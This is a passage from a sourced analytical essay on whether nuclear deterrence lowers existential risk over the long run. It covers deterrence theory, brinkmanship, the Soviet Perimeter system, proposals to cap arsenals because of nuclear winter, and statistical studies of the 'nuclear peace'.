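# Whether deterrence can reduce existential risk over the long run

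## What deterrence is and what counts as an existential risk

Deterrence means preventing an act by persuading whoever might commit it that it would not be worthwhile. Police forces and tax offices practise it, but the term is used mostly for military strategy and, since 1945, for nuclear strategy, where the threat can extend to the destruction of a whole society. Governments that rely on nuclear threats mostly ask whether those threats will prevent a war this year or this decade. Over centuries, it also matters whether such threats make it less likely that humanity dies out or suffers a collapse from which it never recovers.

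### Punishment, denial and what a threat needs

Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt whoever commits an act, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares denial to securing a parked car. A camera or an anti-theft device sends the thief to an easier target without anyone having to threaten him. The two kinds of deterrence call for different military forces. *Deterring Russia and Iran*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, treats the ability to reinforce a region rapidly as a signal of denial, and additional strike forces as a signal of punishment.

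An attack is worth *pG* − *qH* to the attacker, where *p* is the chance that it succeeds, *G* is the value of success, *q* is the chance that the defender carries out its threat, and *H* is the harm this would do. Denial lowers *p*, and punishment raises *H*. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) uses much the same distinction to study how a defender should divide its resources between the two. In that paper, denial disrupts the aggressor's armed forces, while punishment damages what its civilians value.

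A threat needs capability, credibility and communication. Capability means that the defender can inflict *H*. Credibility means that the attacker believes *q* is high enough to matter. Communication means that the attacker knows which act would trigger the response and roughly what the response would be. Deterrence works through the attacker's beliefs, so a weapon the attacker doesn't know about deters nothing. Credibility is the main difficulty between nuclear powers, because a government that carries out its threat may provoke its own destruction.

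Deterrence also depends on the attacker's motive, which the defender only partly controls. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018) examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries, and included detailed histories of four episodes, among them Berlin in the early Cold War and Kuwait in 1990. It found no failure in which the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intentions, but it ranked the aggressor's motivation as the most important factor. Weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter, while those who feel threatened to the point of near paranoia can be impossible to deter. Desperation also seemed to be a more common cause of aggression than opportunism.

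To capture this, the algebra needs one more term, *L*, the loss a government expects from holding back. The government then has reason to attack whenever *pG* − *qH* is greater than −*L*, so a large enough *L* can outweigh a very frightening threat. Mazarr and colleagues studied large conventional attacks on third countries, so their findings apply only loosely to a nuclear standoff between two great powers, but the point about desperation holds whatever the weapon.

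### Mutually assured destruction

Mutually assured destruction (MAD) is a condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. This requires second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. In a crisis, an arsenal that could not survive an attack endangers its owner, because the rival has a reason to destroy it on the ground and the owner has a reason to fire it before that happens.

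The United States and the Soviet Union reached this condition in stages, without either setting out to. The American monopoly on atomic weapons ended with the first Soviet test in 1949, and both countries had tested hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s. For most of that decade, both relied on bombers to deliver the weapons, and an enemy could destroy the bombers on their airfields. Once missiles were placed in hardened silos and, from 1960, on submarines, no attacker could be confident of finding and destroying them all. The American stockpile passed 30,000 warheads in the mid-1960s. The Soviet stockpile peaked at around 40,000 about twenty years later, well after the Soviet Union had a force that could survive an attack.

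The doctrine developed alongside the weapons. American academics, officials and commentators worked out its outlines during the 1960s, according to Payne (2022) in *Deterrence Via Mutual Vulnerability?*. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense for most of that decade, set the standard as the ability to destroy one-third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry in retaliation, according to Scouras (2019) in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*.

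Scouras, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that deterrence depends on how many warheads would reach their targets, which he calls "arriving warheads", rather than on the size of the arsenal. Fewer would arrive than a country owns because some are in storage, an enemy's first strike would destroy others, some missiles would malfunction, and defences would shoot some down.

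This way of counting explains why two governments would agree not to defend themselves. Suppose a country has 2,000 warheads, of which 80 per cent work as intended, and its rival has a defence that can stop 100 of them. If the country strikes first, it launches 1,600 working warheads and 1,500 arrive. If the rival strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of the arsenal, 200 warheads remain, 160 of them work, and the same defence cuts the retaliation to 60. A modest defence is therefore quite valuable to a country that strikes first, because it faces only weakened retaliation, but nearly useless against a full attack. The other side can see this, and it will either build more warheads to restore its second strike or, in a crisis, worry that waiting is fatal.

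The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was an attempt to prevent both reactions. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors at a site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The two governments had in effect agreed to leave most of their own citizens exposed. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) writes that deterrence works because every country in the nuclear age puts itself up as collateral. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, but neither it nor Russia has since built a defence that could stop a large retaliatory strike.

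### Global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills many people worldwide, but humanity can recover from it. Researchers set different thresholds for how severe the disaster must be. Cremades (2026), introducing a survey of emerging dangers in *One Earth*, sets the threshold at the death of roughly a quarter of humanity, or severe disruption of systems such as food, energy or governance.

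An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or lasting tyranny from which humanity never recovers. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His definition, quoted in *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023), covers both the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Because the loss must be permanent, a bloodless dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count, but a war that killed half of humanity, though the worst event in history, would not count if humanity fully recovered over the next three centuries.

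Nuclear war is a global catastrophe on this scheme, but Scouras denies that it is an existential one. He reviews the ways people have thought it could cause human extinction. In 1942, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and calculated that this was virtually impossible. People later feared fallout, and Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach* added to that fear, until scientists understood that fallout is limited in reach, duration and quantity. In the 1970s, the concern was damage to the ozone layer. Since 1983, the main concern has been nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Scouras accepts that a nuclear war could kill billions and set civilisation back by centuries, but he says that few scientists regard nuclear winter as an extinction threat, and he sees "no credible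 scenario" in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the earth.

Scouras's case against extinction is fairly strong, but more confident than the rest of his article allows. He notes that the US Department of Defense leaves nuclear winter out of its planning, and he writes that our knowledge supports only lower bounds on the consequences of nuclear war, which may be much worse. If the upper bound is unknown, he should be slow to rule out extinction. Jonathan Schell, whose book *The Fate of the Earth* did much to spread the fear about ozone, was more careful on this point than Scouras gives him credit for. Schell wrote that it would be equally a misrepresentation to call extinction certain or to say that it "can be ruled out".

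The larger gap concerns collapse. Survivors could repopulate the earth without rebuilding anything like the civilisation they lost, and Scouras does not argue that they would rebuild it. In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that a severe nuclear winter could condemn humanity to irretrievable collapse, and he quotes work by Seth Baum and colleagues saying that survivors would be unlikely to recover advanced civilisation. Rohlfing, in *The Myth of "Just" Nuclear Deterrence*, also treats the danger as potentially existential and mentions extinction "or nearly so" among the possible results. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a middle position. According to expanding.mind's *The Precipice*, an outline of his book, he judges extinction from nuclear war unlikely but thinks a full war could cause global collapse.

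Industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide, so there are no cases of recovery or failed recovery to learn from. The reasonable position is that nuclear war is a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one, with some chance of permanent collapse that no one can measure well. If humanity could recover from most nuclear wars, preventing one would save an enormous number of lives but lower existential risk by much less than the death toll suggests.

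### Whose survival

Deterrence theory usually takes the state as the thing to protect. Nathan Sears's *Existential Security* (2020) instead proposes a framework for security policy that protects humankind, against threats of human origin that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. Its lower limit is looser than Bostrom's, since it does not require the collapse to be permanent. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears argued that putting national security first no longer makes sense under what he called "survival interdependence". Gunitsky, who sat on his doctoral committee, explains the phrase as a condition in which each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not it recognises this.

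Sears also claimed that applying the national-security frame to existential threats could make them worse, and his dissertation suggests how. Its abstract, reproduced in *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers three attempts to treat a danger as a threat to everyone: the effort to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and efforts on artificial intelligence since 2014. Sears found that such attempts fail when great powers come to fear each other more than they fear the common danger, and so put their own power first.

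Deterrence fits this pattern well. It may keep a country safe from its rival for decades, which is success by the standards of national security. But it does so by keeping weapons ready for use, which endangers everyone else, including people in countries with no part in the conflict. In *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, Considine (2025) points out the oddity that survival has come to depend on the threat of total annihilation.

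Hobson and Corry admire Sears's work but worry about where it might lead. They point out that somebody has to decide what "humanity" needs, most likely the states and officials who already hold power. Emergency measures taken in the name of humanity could then serve a dominant group's interests. This objection is more about who enforces Sears's standard than about the standard itself, and it applies strongly to any proposal for a single authority over a dangerous technology. Existential security is the right standard for a question about extinction and permanent collapse. A policy fails that standard if it makes one country safer but raises the risk to humanity as a whole.

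### The question in its exact form

Nuclear threats remove some existential risk if they prevent even a few wars that would have ended in permanent collapse, but they also create risk. Rohlfing argues that deterrence addresses only the deliberate use of nuclear weapons, while the thousands of weapons and ready-to-fire missiles it requires raise the risk of use through accident, false warning or blunder. She considers these routes as likely as a deliberate decision, though she gives no figures. The added risk also includes arms races that produce more dangerous weapons and the loss of any cooperation that rivalry prevents. Deterrence lowers existential risk overall if it removes more risk than it adds across the whole period in question. Over centuries, a yearly danger too small to notice can make up most of the total.

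Counting in this way can reverse familiar judgements. Scouras warns that cutting arsenals might make nuclear war less destructive and therefore more likely, and he doubts that this would be a good trade. In an invented example, large arsenals carry a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in a century, and one such war in 50 leads to permanent collapse, so the existential risk is 1 in 500. Small arsenals double the chance of war to 20 per cent, but only one war in 1,000 leads to permanent collapse, so the existential risk falls to 1 in 5,000. Whether to accept that exchange is also a moral question, since the additional wars would kill people. But the example shows that preventing war and preventing existential catastrophe are separate aims, and that a policy can advance one at the expense of the other.

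Whether deterrence reduces existential risk also depends on the alternative. Nuclear threats might compare well with a world of armed rivals that have no stable deterrence between them, but badly with verified disarmament or an effective global authority, if either is attainable. Whatever the alternative, deterrence helps in the long run only if it lowers the total chance of existential catastrophe, including the danger that the threat itself creates.

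## How a threat of mutual destruction restrains a rival, and how destructive it must be

Having second-strike forces doesn't give a government a reason to use them. By the time it has to decide, deterrence has already failed, and firing back will save none of the people the threat existed to protect. Retaliating against a limited attack may also provoke a far larger one. In *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?*, Lewis-Jones describes how NATO could face this decision now. In this scenario, Russia seizes territory in the Baltic states and fires one or a few low-yield weapons at NATO forces. NATO can retaliate and begin a limited nuclear war that perhaps nobody can stop, or back down and accept defeat.

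A rival that expects the defender to back down will estimate that *q*, the chance that the defender carries out its threat, is close to zero, however large the harm *H* would be. Strategists have therefore looked for ways to raise *q* without requiring a leader to choose mutual destruction. Some methods leave the outcome partly to chance, while others spread the authority to fire among several people or give it to a machine.

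### The threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government can threaten to do something that might start a war, instead of threatening to start one on purpose. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" and gave it a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960). History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his best-known illustration, in which two climbers, roped together at the edge of a crevasse, are arguing. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since the jumper would die too. But one of them can edge towards the drop, where the ice is slippery, and the other then has a reason to give way even though nobody intends to fall.

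In a crisis between nuclear powers, missiles are on alert, officers are tired and radar operators have to interpret ambiguous signals, so a war could start that neither side intended. Brinkmanship means deliberately raising this shared risk until one side gives in.

A threat can deter a challenger even if the defender would almost certainly not carry it out. Suppose the challenger gains 1 if the defender yields and loses 100 if there is a war. If pressing on leads to war with probability *q*, and otherwise the defender yields, the challenger's expected payoff is (1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 100. This is negative once *q* exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. In general, the threshold is *G*/(*G* + *H*), where *G* is the gain if the defender yields and *H* is the loss from war. A challenger that values the same prize at 50, with the same loss from war, therefore gives up only when the chance of war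 exceeds 50/150, or one third.

Desperation raises the threshold, as greed does. If the challenger also expects a loss *L* from holding back, the threshold becomes (*G* + *L*)/(*G* + *H*). A government that would gain only 1 by winning but lose 20 by holding back will accept a risk of up to 21 per cent. This helps explain why Mazarr and colleagues found that frightened aggressors are much harder to deter than opportunists.

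Using the threat of mutual destruction to keep the peace in ordinary disputes is more dangerous than the low threshold in the first case suggests. The 1 per cent risk has to be real, because a rival that sees through a bluff will treat the risk as zero. To make it real, a state must keep forces and procedures that could actually get out of control, and both sides run the risk again in each crisis. If each side knew exactly how much danger the other would accept, the less determined one would concede at the start, but they usually find this out only by refusing to back down.

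*Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2023) counts more than twenty nuclear crises during the Cold War and at least five since. If 25 crises each carried a 1 per cent chance of war, the chance of at least one war would be 22 per cent. Nobody knows the true chance for any of these crises, and it surely varied a great deal between them.

### Resolve, military power and emotion

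The political scientist Robert Powell (1988) formally modeled brinkmanship as a bargaining game in which each state is unsure of its adversary's resolve. Resolve, in this kind of model, is the greatest risk of disaster that a state will accept rather than give in. The challenger that values its prize at 50 has a resolve of one third. A state with less resolve than that may still escalate slightly, because the other side might back down first. If both states reason this way, they can end up in a war that neither would have risked had it known the other's resolve, even if both are rational.

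Most accounts of brinkmanship had left out military strength and treated a crisis as purely a contest of nerve. Powell thought they had assumed this rather than shown it. The Saltzman Institute's announcement of his Waltz lecture, *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), describes a trade-off. A state that uses more force is more likely to win if events stay under control, but it also raises the risk that they won't. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) models this trade-off and finds that the challenger uses less military power when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender.

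This result suggests that a nuclear threat may make attacks smaller without preventing them. Whether that is safer depends on what small attacks lead to. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* opens with a passage in which Schelling argued that a main consequence of limited war, and possibly a main purpose, is to raise the risk of a larger one. So a defender who faces a smaller attack may still be at risk of a larger war.

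The Soviet military leader Nikolai Ogarkov maintained that any use of nuclear weapons would unavoidably lead to massive use. Gelii Batenin, a general who had worked for Ogarkov's deputy, Sergei Akhromeyev, explained why in a 1993 interview collected for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995). Ogarkov believed that limited use would almost certainly become massive, and he feared that NATO would be more likely to start a limited nuclear war if it thought the Soviet Union might fight one. Akhromeyev was more willing to consider selective strikes, which suggests that Ogarkov's position was partly a posture. It was a sensible way to deter the first use of nuclear weapons, but being bound by it after that first use would have been terrible.

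All of these approaches assume that leaders can choose roughly how much to leave to chance. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, doubt this because human emotions can introduce chance into bargaining in ways that contradict the rational model's predictions. A humiliated leader might take a step they had ruled out a week earlier. This is a serious problem for the arithmetic above, because even if the threshold is 1 per cent, a defender cannot simply set the risk at 2 per cent and may be running a 10 per cent risk without knowing it.

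### Delegation and the doomsday machine

An attacker might hope to escape retaliation by killing the people who could order it. One answer is to let more people give the order. Bruce Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that American commanders traditionally had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Versions of this arrangement existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed that it was still in force. He added that the American and Russian military establishments both held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, despite a widespread belief that only the presidents could supply them.

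Delegating the authority to fire makes retaliation more likely, because neither killing the leader nor the leader's reluctance can then prevent it. But it also lets more people fire by mistake. If communications failed and a false report of an explosion arrived, a commander might think the conditions for using that authority had been met. Reserving the decision to one leader avoids this danger but creates others.

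Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took this logic to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, buried deep underground, built only to destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. This removes the credibility problem, because no one has to decide whether to retaliate after an attack, and so the attacker can't frighten or persuade anyone out of it.

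Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. His doomsday machine does well on most of these but is uncontrollable, because once it starts, nobody can limit the damage or decide that the attack was a mistake. Kahn rejected it because a failure would kill too many people too automatically. It is one of the worst deterrents for existential risk because, although it might make nuclear war rarer than any other deterrent could, a single failure would kill everyone.

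His thought experiment poses a problem for anyone who relies on ordinary nuclear threats. If they reject the machine because it puts everyone's life at risk, they have to say how many lives it is acceptable to risk.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, that somewhat resembled Kahn's machine. But it launched ordinary nuclear missiles and could not have destroyed the world by itself. Blair based his account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details.

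In a crisis, the Soviet General Staff would send a radio station near Moscow a message that contained part of the codes for unlocking the missiles and allowed the station to act on its own. If equipment there detected both a loss of communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, it would assemble a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to communications rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets would launch automatically and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, broadcast the order to intercontinental missiles, which could then launch without help from their crews. The Soviets tested the system on 13 November 1984, when a communications rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to the Kamchatka peninsula.

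Sources disagree about how much people could still decide. Blair wrote that the radio station needed only a small team to carry out mechanical procedures and that the rest was automatic. RAND describes a system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. But Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist who said he and his subordinates had designed the automatic version, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that the Soviet Union never adopted it. His design used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leadership was dead or unable to communicate. Two of his superiors approved it, but Akhromeyev then rejected it, apparently after he had become chief of the General Staff in September 1984, on the advice of another general, Varfolomei Korobushin.

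Surikov's testimony deserves weight because a designer has little obvious reason to deny that his own invention went into service. But it comes from an interviewer's notes rather than a transcript, and he may not have known everything the General Staff installed later. His account is compatible with most of Blair's. The command rockets existed and worked, leaders had to activate the system in advance, and some people remained on duty. Whether those people could refuse is the most important question about the system, and it remains unclear.

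Perimeter's purpose is also puzzling, because the Soviet Union did not announce the system, and a threat cannot deter a rival who does not know about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the same objection arises. Two Soviet veterans of the programme, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said in a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* that the system existed to restrain Soviet leaders instead. A leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and Moscow was destroyed.

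This makes sense if Soviet leaders otherwise felt they had to shoot first. Surikov said they did, because knowledgeable people doubted that Soviet missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond. Akhromeyev, in the same collection, said that pre-emption had not even been technically possible until very recently. If Surikov was right, Perimeter may have reduced the danger of a hasty launch while adding a new way for a war to start by accident. Blair thought the risk of such an accident was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis.

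### How much destruction is enough

In the threshold formula, more destruction can make up for less credibility. A challenger that values its prize at 50 is deterred by a one-in-three chance of a war that would do it 100 in harm. If the harm would be 1,000, a chance of about 5 per cent is enough. But the formula leaves out two drawbacks of building the largest possible arsenal. If a war starts by accident, the extra destruction is pure loss, since nobody was weighing gains against losses. A defender that expects its own retaliation to ruin the world, itself included, also has even less reason to retaliate. Scouras and colleagues warn that a government which takes nuclear winter seriously may lose the will to carry out its threats, in which case *q* falls as *H* rises.

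The geographer Seth Baum proposed a ceiling on *H*. In *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, Baum (2015) defines winter-safe deterrence as military force that can meet the deterrence goals of today's nuclear states without risking catastrophic nuclear winter. He recommends a limit of about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons worldwide.

He starts with a series of simulations in which India and Pakistan each use 50 such weapons on the other's cities. The fires send about 5 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. Temperatures fall by about 1.25°C within the first year and are still 0.5°C below normal a decade later. Crop yields in China and the American Midwest fall by around 10 to 30 per cent, and according to one analysis, at least two billion people would be at risk of starvation. Using 4,000 weapons could produce 150 million tonnes of smoke and lower temperatures by about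 8°C. For comparison, the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 lowered temperatures by about 0.5°C and led to the "year without a summer".

The number 50 is Baum's cautious judgement and does not come from any of these simulations. He chose it because nobody knows how people would cope with the cold, and because a permanent collapse would be so bad that even a small chance of it is worth avoiding. He would start with a low limit and raise it as research ruled out the worst outcomes, which is a reasonable way to treat an irreversible danger.

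Fifty weapons shared among nine nuclear-armed states would leave five or six each. Estimates of the minimum that deterrence requires range from 10 to 1,700 survivable weapons, according to Baum, and most are between about 100 and 500 for a single country. He therefore looked for other weapons to fill the gap. He thought the most promising were non-contagious biological weapons such as anthrax, neutron bombs that explode high enough not to start fires, and nuclear explosions at high altitude that would destroy electrical equipment. He excluded contagious diseases because they could themselves cause a global catastrophe.

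Scouras and colleagues reject the biological proposal as illegal, largely uncontrollable and possibly more repugnant than nuclear weapons. Baum (2015), in *Winter-safe deterrence as a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk*, replied to a journal symposium that included "Denying disarmament" and "Discontent with winter-safe deterrence". He had called his conclusions tentative from the start, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons* quotes him telling governments not to adopt such weapons without more careful study. The critics' case is stronger here. Reviving state biological weapons programmes would damage one of the few treaties that bans an entire class of weapon, and a programme that begins with anthrax could expand to other agents. But this objection doesn't weaken the case for a ceiling on nuclear arsenals, because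 it applies only to the proposed substitutes.

Pearce and Denkenberger (2018), in *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities*, tried to find a ceiling on a country's nuclear arsenal by estimating the harm its weapons would do to its own people. They assumed that the country attacks, nobody retaliates, and it is harmed only through the climate and the food supply. They chose the United States as the best case because it is rich and has enough farmland to feed itself without trade. They ran the calculation many times, each time drawing values from ranges for uncertain inputs such as the amount of soot and the loss of crops.

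| Weapons the United States uses abroad | Expected American deaths from starvation |
|---|---|
| 7,000 | 5 million |
| 1,000 | 140,000 |
| 100 | 0 |

Even if only 100 weapons were used, about 5 per cent of Americans would face extremely precarious food supplies. Hitting China's largest cities with 100 weapons would kill at least 34 million people, about 2.5 per cent of the country's population, which Pearce and Denkenberger consider enough to deter any rational government. They conclude that no country should keep more than 100 warheads.

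Their broader point, that a bigger arsenal adds less and less deterrence while the damage to its owner keeps rising, is persuasive. The exact limit is much less certain. The model covers no arsenals between 100 and 1,000 weapons, so it cannot show that 200 would be too many. A government fighting for its survival might also accept 140,000 deaths. And 34 million deaths is a far lower standard than McNamara's one-third of the Soviet population, though it is hard to imagine a dispute worth that many deaths.

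The two proposals also differ in that Pearce and Denkenberger count harm to the country that owns the weapons, while Baum counts harm to humanity. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states kept 100 warheads, the world would have 900, 18 times Baum's limit.

### Objections to smaller arsenals

Small arsenals could tempt an enemy to strike first. Fear of a first strike can make one more likely, because each side might attack if it fears that the other is about to attack out of the same fear. Schelling (1958) recognised this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, where he examined whether a modest chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect.

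When arsenals are very small, a few hidden weapons can make a first strike much more likely to succeed. In a simple example, two rivals each have ten weapons at ten separate sites, and each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the site it attacks. If one side fires all ten, it has about a 35 per cent chance of destroying all of its rival's weapons, and it has none left afterwards. But if it has hidden another ten, it can aim two at every site, and the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Between rivals with 500 weapons each, ten hidden warheads would make almost no difference. Very low limits therefore need much better verification than moderate ones, yet inspectors who confirm where the weapons are may also make them easier to attack, a problem Baum acknowledges. He also notes that a large force of precise conventional missiles, which a limit on nuclear warheads would not cover,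 might someday destroy much of a nuclear arsenal.

Pearce and Denkenberger would put the 100 warheads on submarines or aircraft, where an enemy would struggle to destroy them. But if a country divided 100 warheads equally among four submarines and had only one at sea, a surprise attack on the ports would leave it with 25. Pearce and Denkenberger accept that more work is needed on how first strikes and missile defences would affect small arsenals. By their own figures, a single American submarine with 144 warheads of 100 kilotons each could produce about 23 million tonnes of soot, more than four times as much as the India–Pakistan war in Baum's paper.

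Small arsenals might also make war more likely by making it less terrible, as Scouras warned. Scouras and colleagues add that if both sides fear nuclear winter, they may come to believe that a small nuclear war would stay small, and so become less afraid of starting one. Lower severity can still outweigh higher frequency, which may rise only slightly over much of the range. For a challenger that would gain 1, halving the harm from 100 to 50 raises the probability of harm needed to deter it only from 1 per cent to 2.

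These arguments support deep cuts, but not to just a few warheads. Cutting from thousands of warheads to a few hundred that could survive an attack would weaken deterrence only slightly, since the damage they could do would still outweigh almost anything a rival could gain by attacking. Cutting from a few hundred to five or six would leave each country relying on inspectors it might not trust and on hiding places that might not stay secret. On present knowledge, the first cut would probably reduce existential risk, but the second could increase it unless verification became far better.

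### The evidence on nuclear winter

How far it is worth cutting nuclear arsenals depends on how much smoke a given war would produce. Carl Sagan, who helped discover nuclear winter, suggested that a safe world total lay between 500 and 2,000 warheads, far above Baum's 50. Scouras and colleagues accept the basic mechanism but identify two disputed unknowns, which are how much material would burn and how much of the soot would rise high enough to stay aloft. Different answers can change the predicted winter from severe to moderate, or from moderate to barely noticeable.

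At the request of Congress, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed this evidence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The report did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout, but set out four war scenarios for others to model, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warheads. It criticised many earlier studies for assuming exchanges of tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's stockpiles contain. It also criticised some for assuming that countries would use all their warheads, when about half seemed more likely.

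The committee found the greatest uncertainty in the first and last steps of the chain. Researchers know little about what modern cities contain that could burn, how blast and fire interact, or whether the smoke would reach the stratosphere, and no one can predict how governments, markets and hungry people would then behave. Errors at each step carry over into the next. The committee called for teams to run different models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do.

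Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. Baum was more confident a decade earlier, noting that two research groups in different countries had obtained similar results with different climate models. Their agreement is evidence of what a given amount of smoke would do, but much weaker evidence of how much smoke there would be. On the amount of smoke, the National Academies' caution is more convincing.

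Recent discussion has not ruled out the most severe projections. At Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), participants discussed scenarios in which large amounts of soot cause severe crop losses and shrink fish stocks, so fishing could not make up for failed harvests. In some of these scenarios, temperatures fall by more than they did in the last glacial maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age. Speakers also stressed that interconnected supply chains would spread the damage to countries far from the fighting.

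Uncertainty of this kind would normally encourage governments to insure against the worst case, but none appears to have changed its war plans to account for nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues think this is partly because each side benefits if only its rival worries about nuclear winter, since the worried side will be more reluctant to fight or retaliate. In the 1980s, Soviet officials publicly accepted the theory and criticised Western sceptics, but there is no record that they changed their strategy or stockpiles because of it. Mikhail Gorbachev later called nuclear winter a great stimulus to action. Baum takes this as a sign of its influence, but Scouras and colleagues found little evidence of such influence from the time. They still want the United States to stop ignoring the subject, because deterrence may fail and any major nuclear power could cause a nuclear winter on its own.

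In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to create an independent panel of 21 experts to produce a new assessment of the effects of nuclear war. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, its mandate covers physical and social effects from the first days to decades later. It includes radiation, which the National Academies left out. UNA-UK records that 144 countries voted in favour, including China, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. The panel has a very tight budget, according to Williams, and its final report is due in 2027.

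## Whether nuclear deterrence has made great-power war rarer

The main argument for keeping nuclear weapons is that they prevent wars. Two world wars began 25 years apart, but since 1945 no two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a major war against each other. The "nuclear peace" hypothesis attributes this to fear of nuclear retaliation. Its best-known defender, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, argued that countries expected to behave terribly once they had the bomb have often done the opposite. Good Authority, a political science website, gives the example of China. Both superpowers considered attacking China to stop Mao from getting the bomb, yet Chinese foreign policy arguably became more cautious once he had it.

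Steward calculates in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* that nuclear-armed countries have made up an average of 3.75 per cent of the world's states since 1946 but have taken part in 19.8 per cent of its wars. They fought on opposite sides only once, when India and Pakistan clashed in Kargil, Kashmir, in 1999. But nuclear weapons haven't always deterred states without them. Chinese troops fought Americans in Korea before China had the bomb, and Egypt, Syria and Argentina later attacked nuclear-armed states or territory they held. On this raw record, the hypothesis is most plausible in a narrow form, that two nuclear-armed states avoid large wars with each other.

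### Comparing pairs of states

Most statistical tests treat each pair of states in each year as one observation, called a dyad-year. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) analyzed a large set of dyad-years, controlled for other influences on war, and found that the odds of war "precipitously drop" when both states have nuclear weapons. He estimated that pairs without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times as likely to go to war.

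No plausible cause has an effect that large. Steward attributes it to separation, which occurs when an event never happens in one of the groups being compared. Rauchhaus's data contained no war between two nuclear-armed states, so the best estimate of their odds of war was zero and the ratio between the two groups' odds was infinite. Software that isn't designed for this tends to report an arbitrary, enormous number instead. Bell and Miller (2013) wrote that a computational error had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

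The analysis in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015) uses a method that keeps such estimates finite. If Kargil does not count as a war, non-nuclear pairs were about 1.6 times as likely to fight as nuclear pairs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 30. If Kargil does count, the ratio falls to 0.47, meaning nuclear pairs were about twice as likely to fight, with an interval from 0.08 to 3. Kargil's status depends on roughly 100 battle deaths, because the usual threshold for a war is 1,000. The classification of this one small conflict therefore determines whether nuclear weapons appear to prevent war or cause it, and both intervals are consistent with no effect.

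They can't rule out a large effect either. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, count only 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, with a total of 1,115 dyad-years. Even if none of these pairs had ever fought, the record would be statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one war every 370 dyad-years. Of the 44 pairs, 25 had no conflict of any kind, and some of those, such as Britain and France, were allies with no reason to fight.

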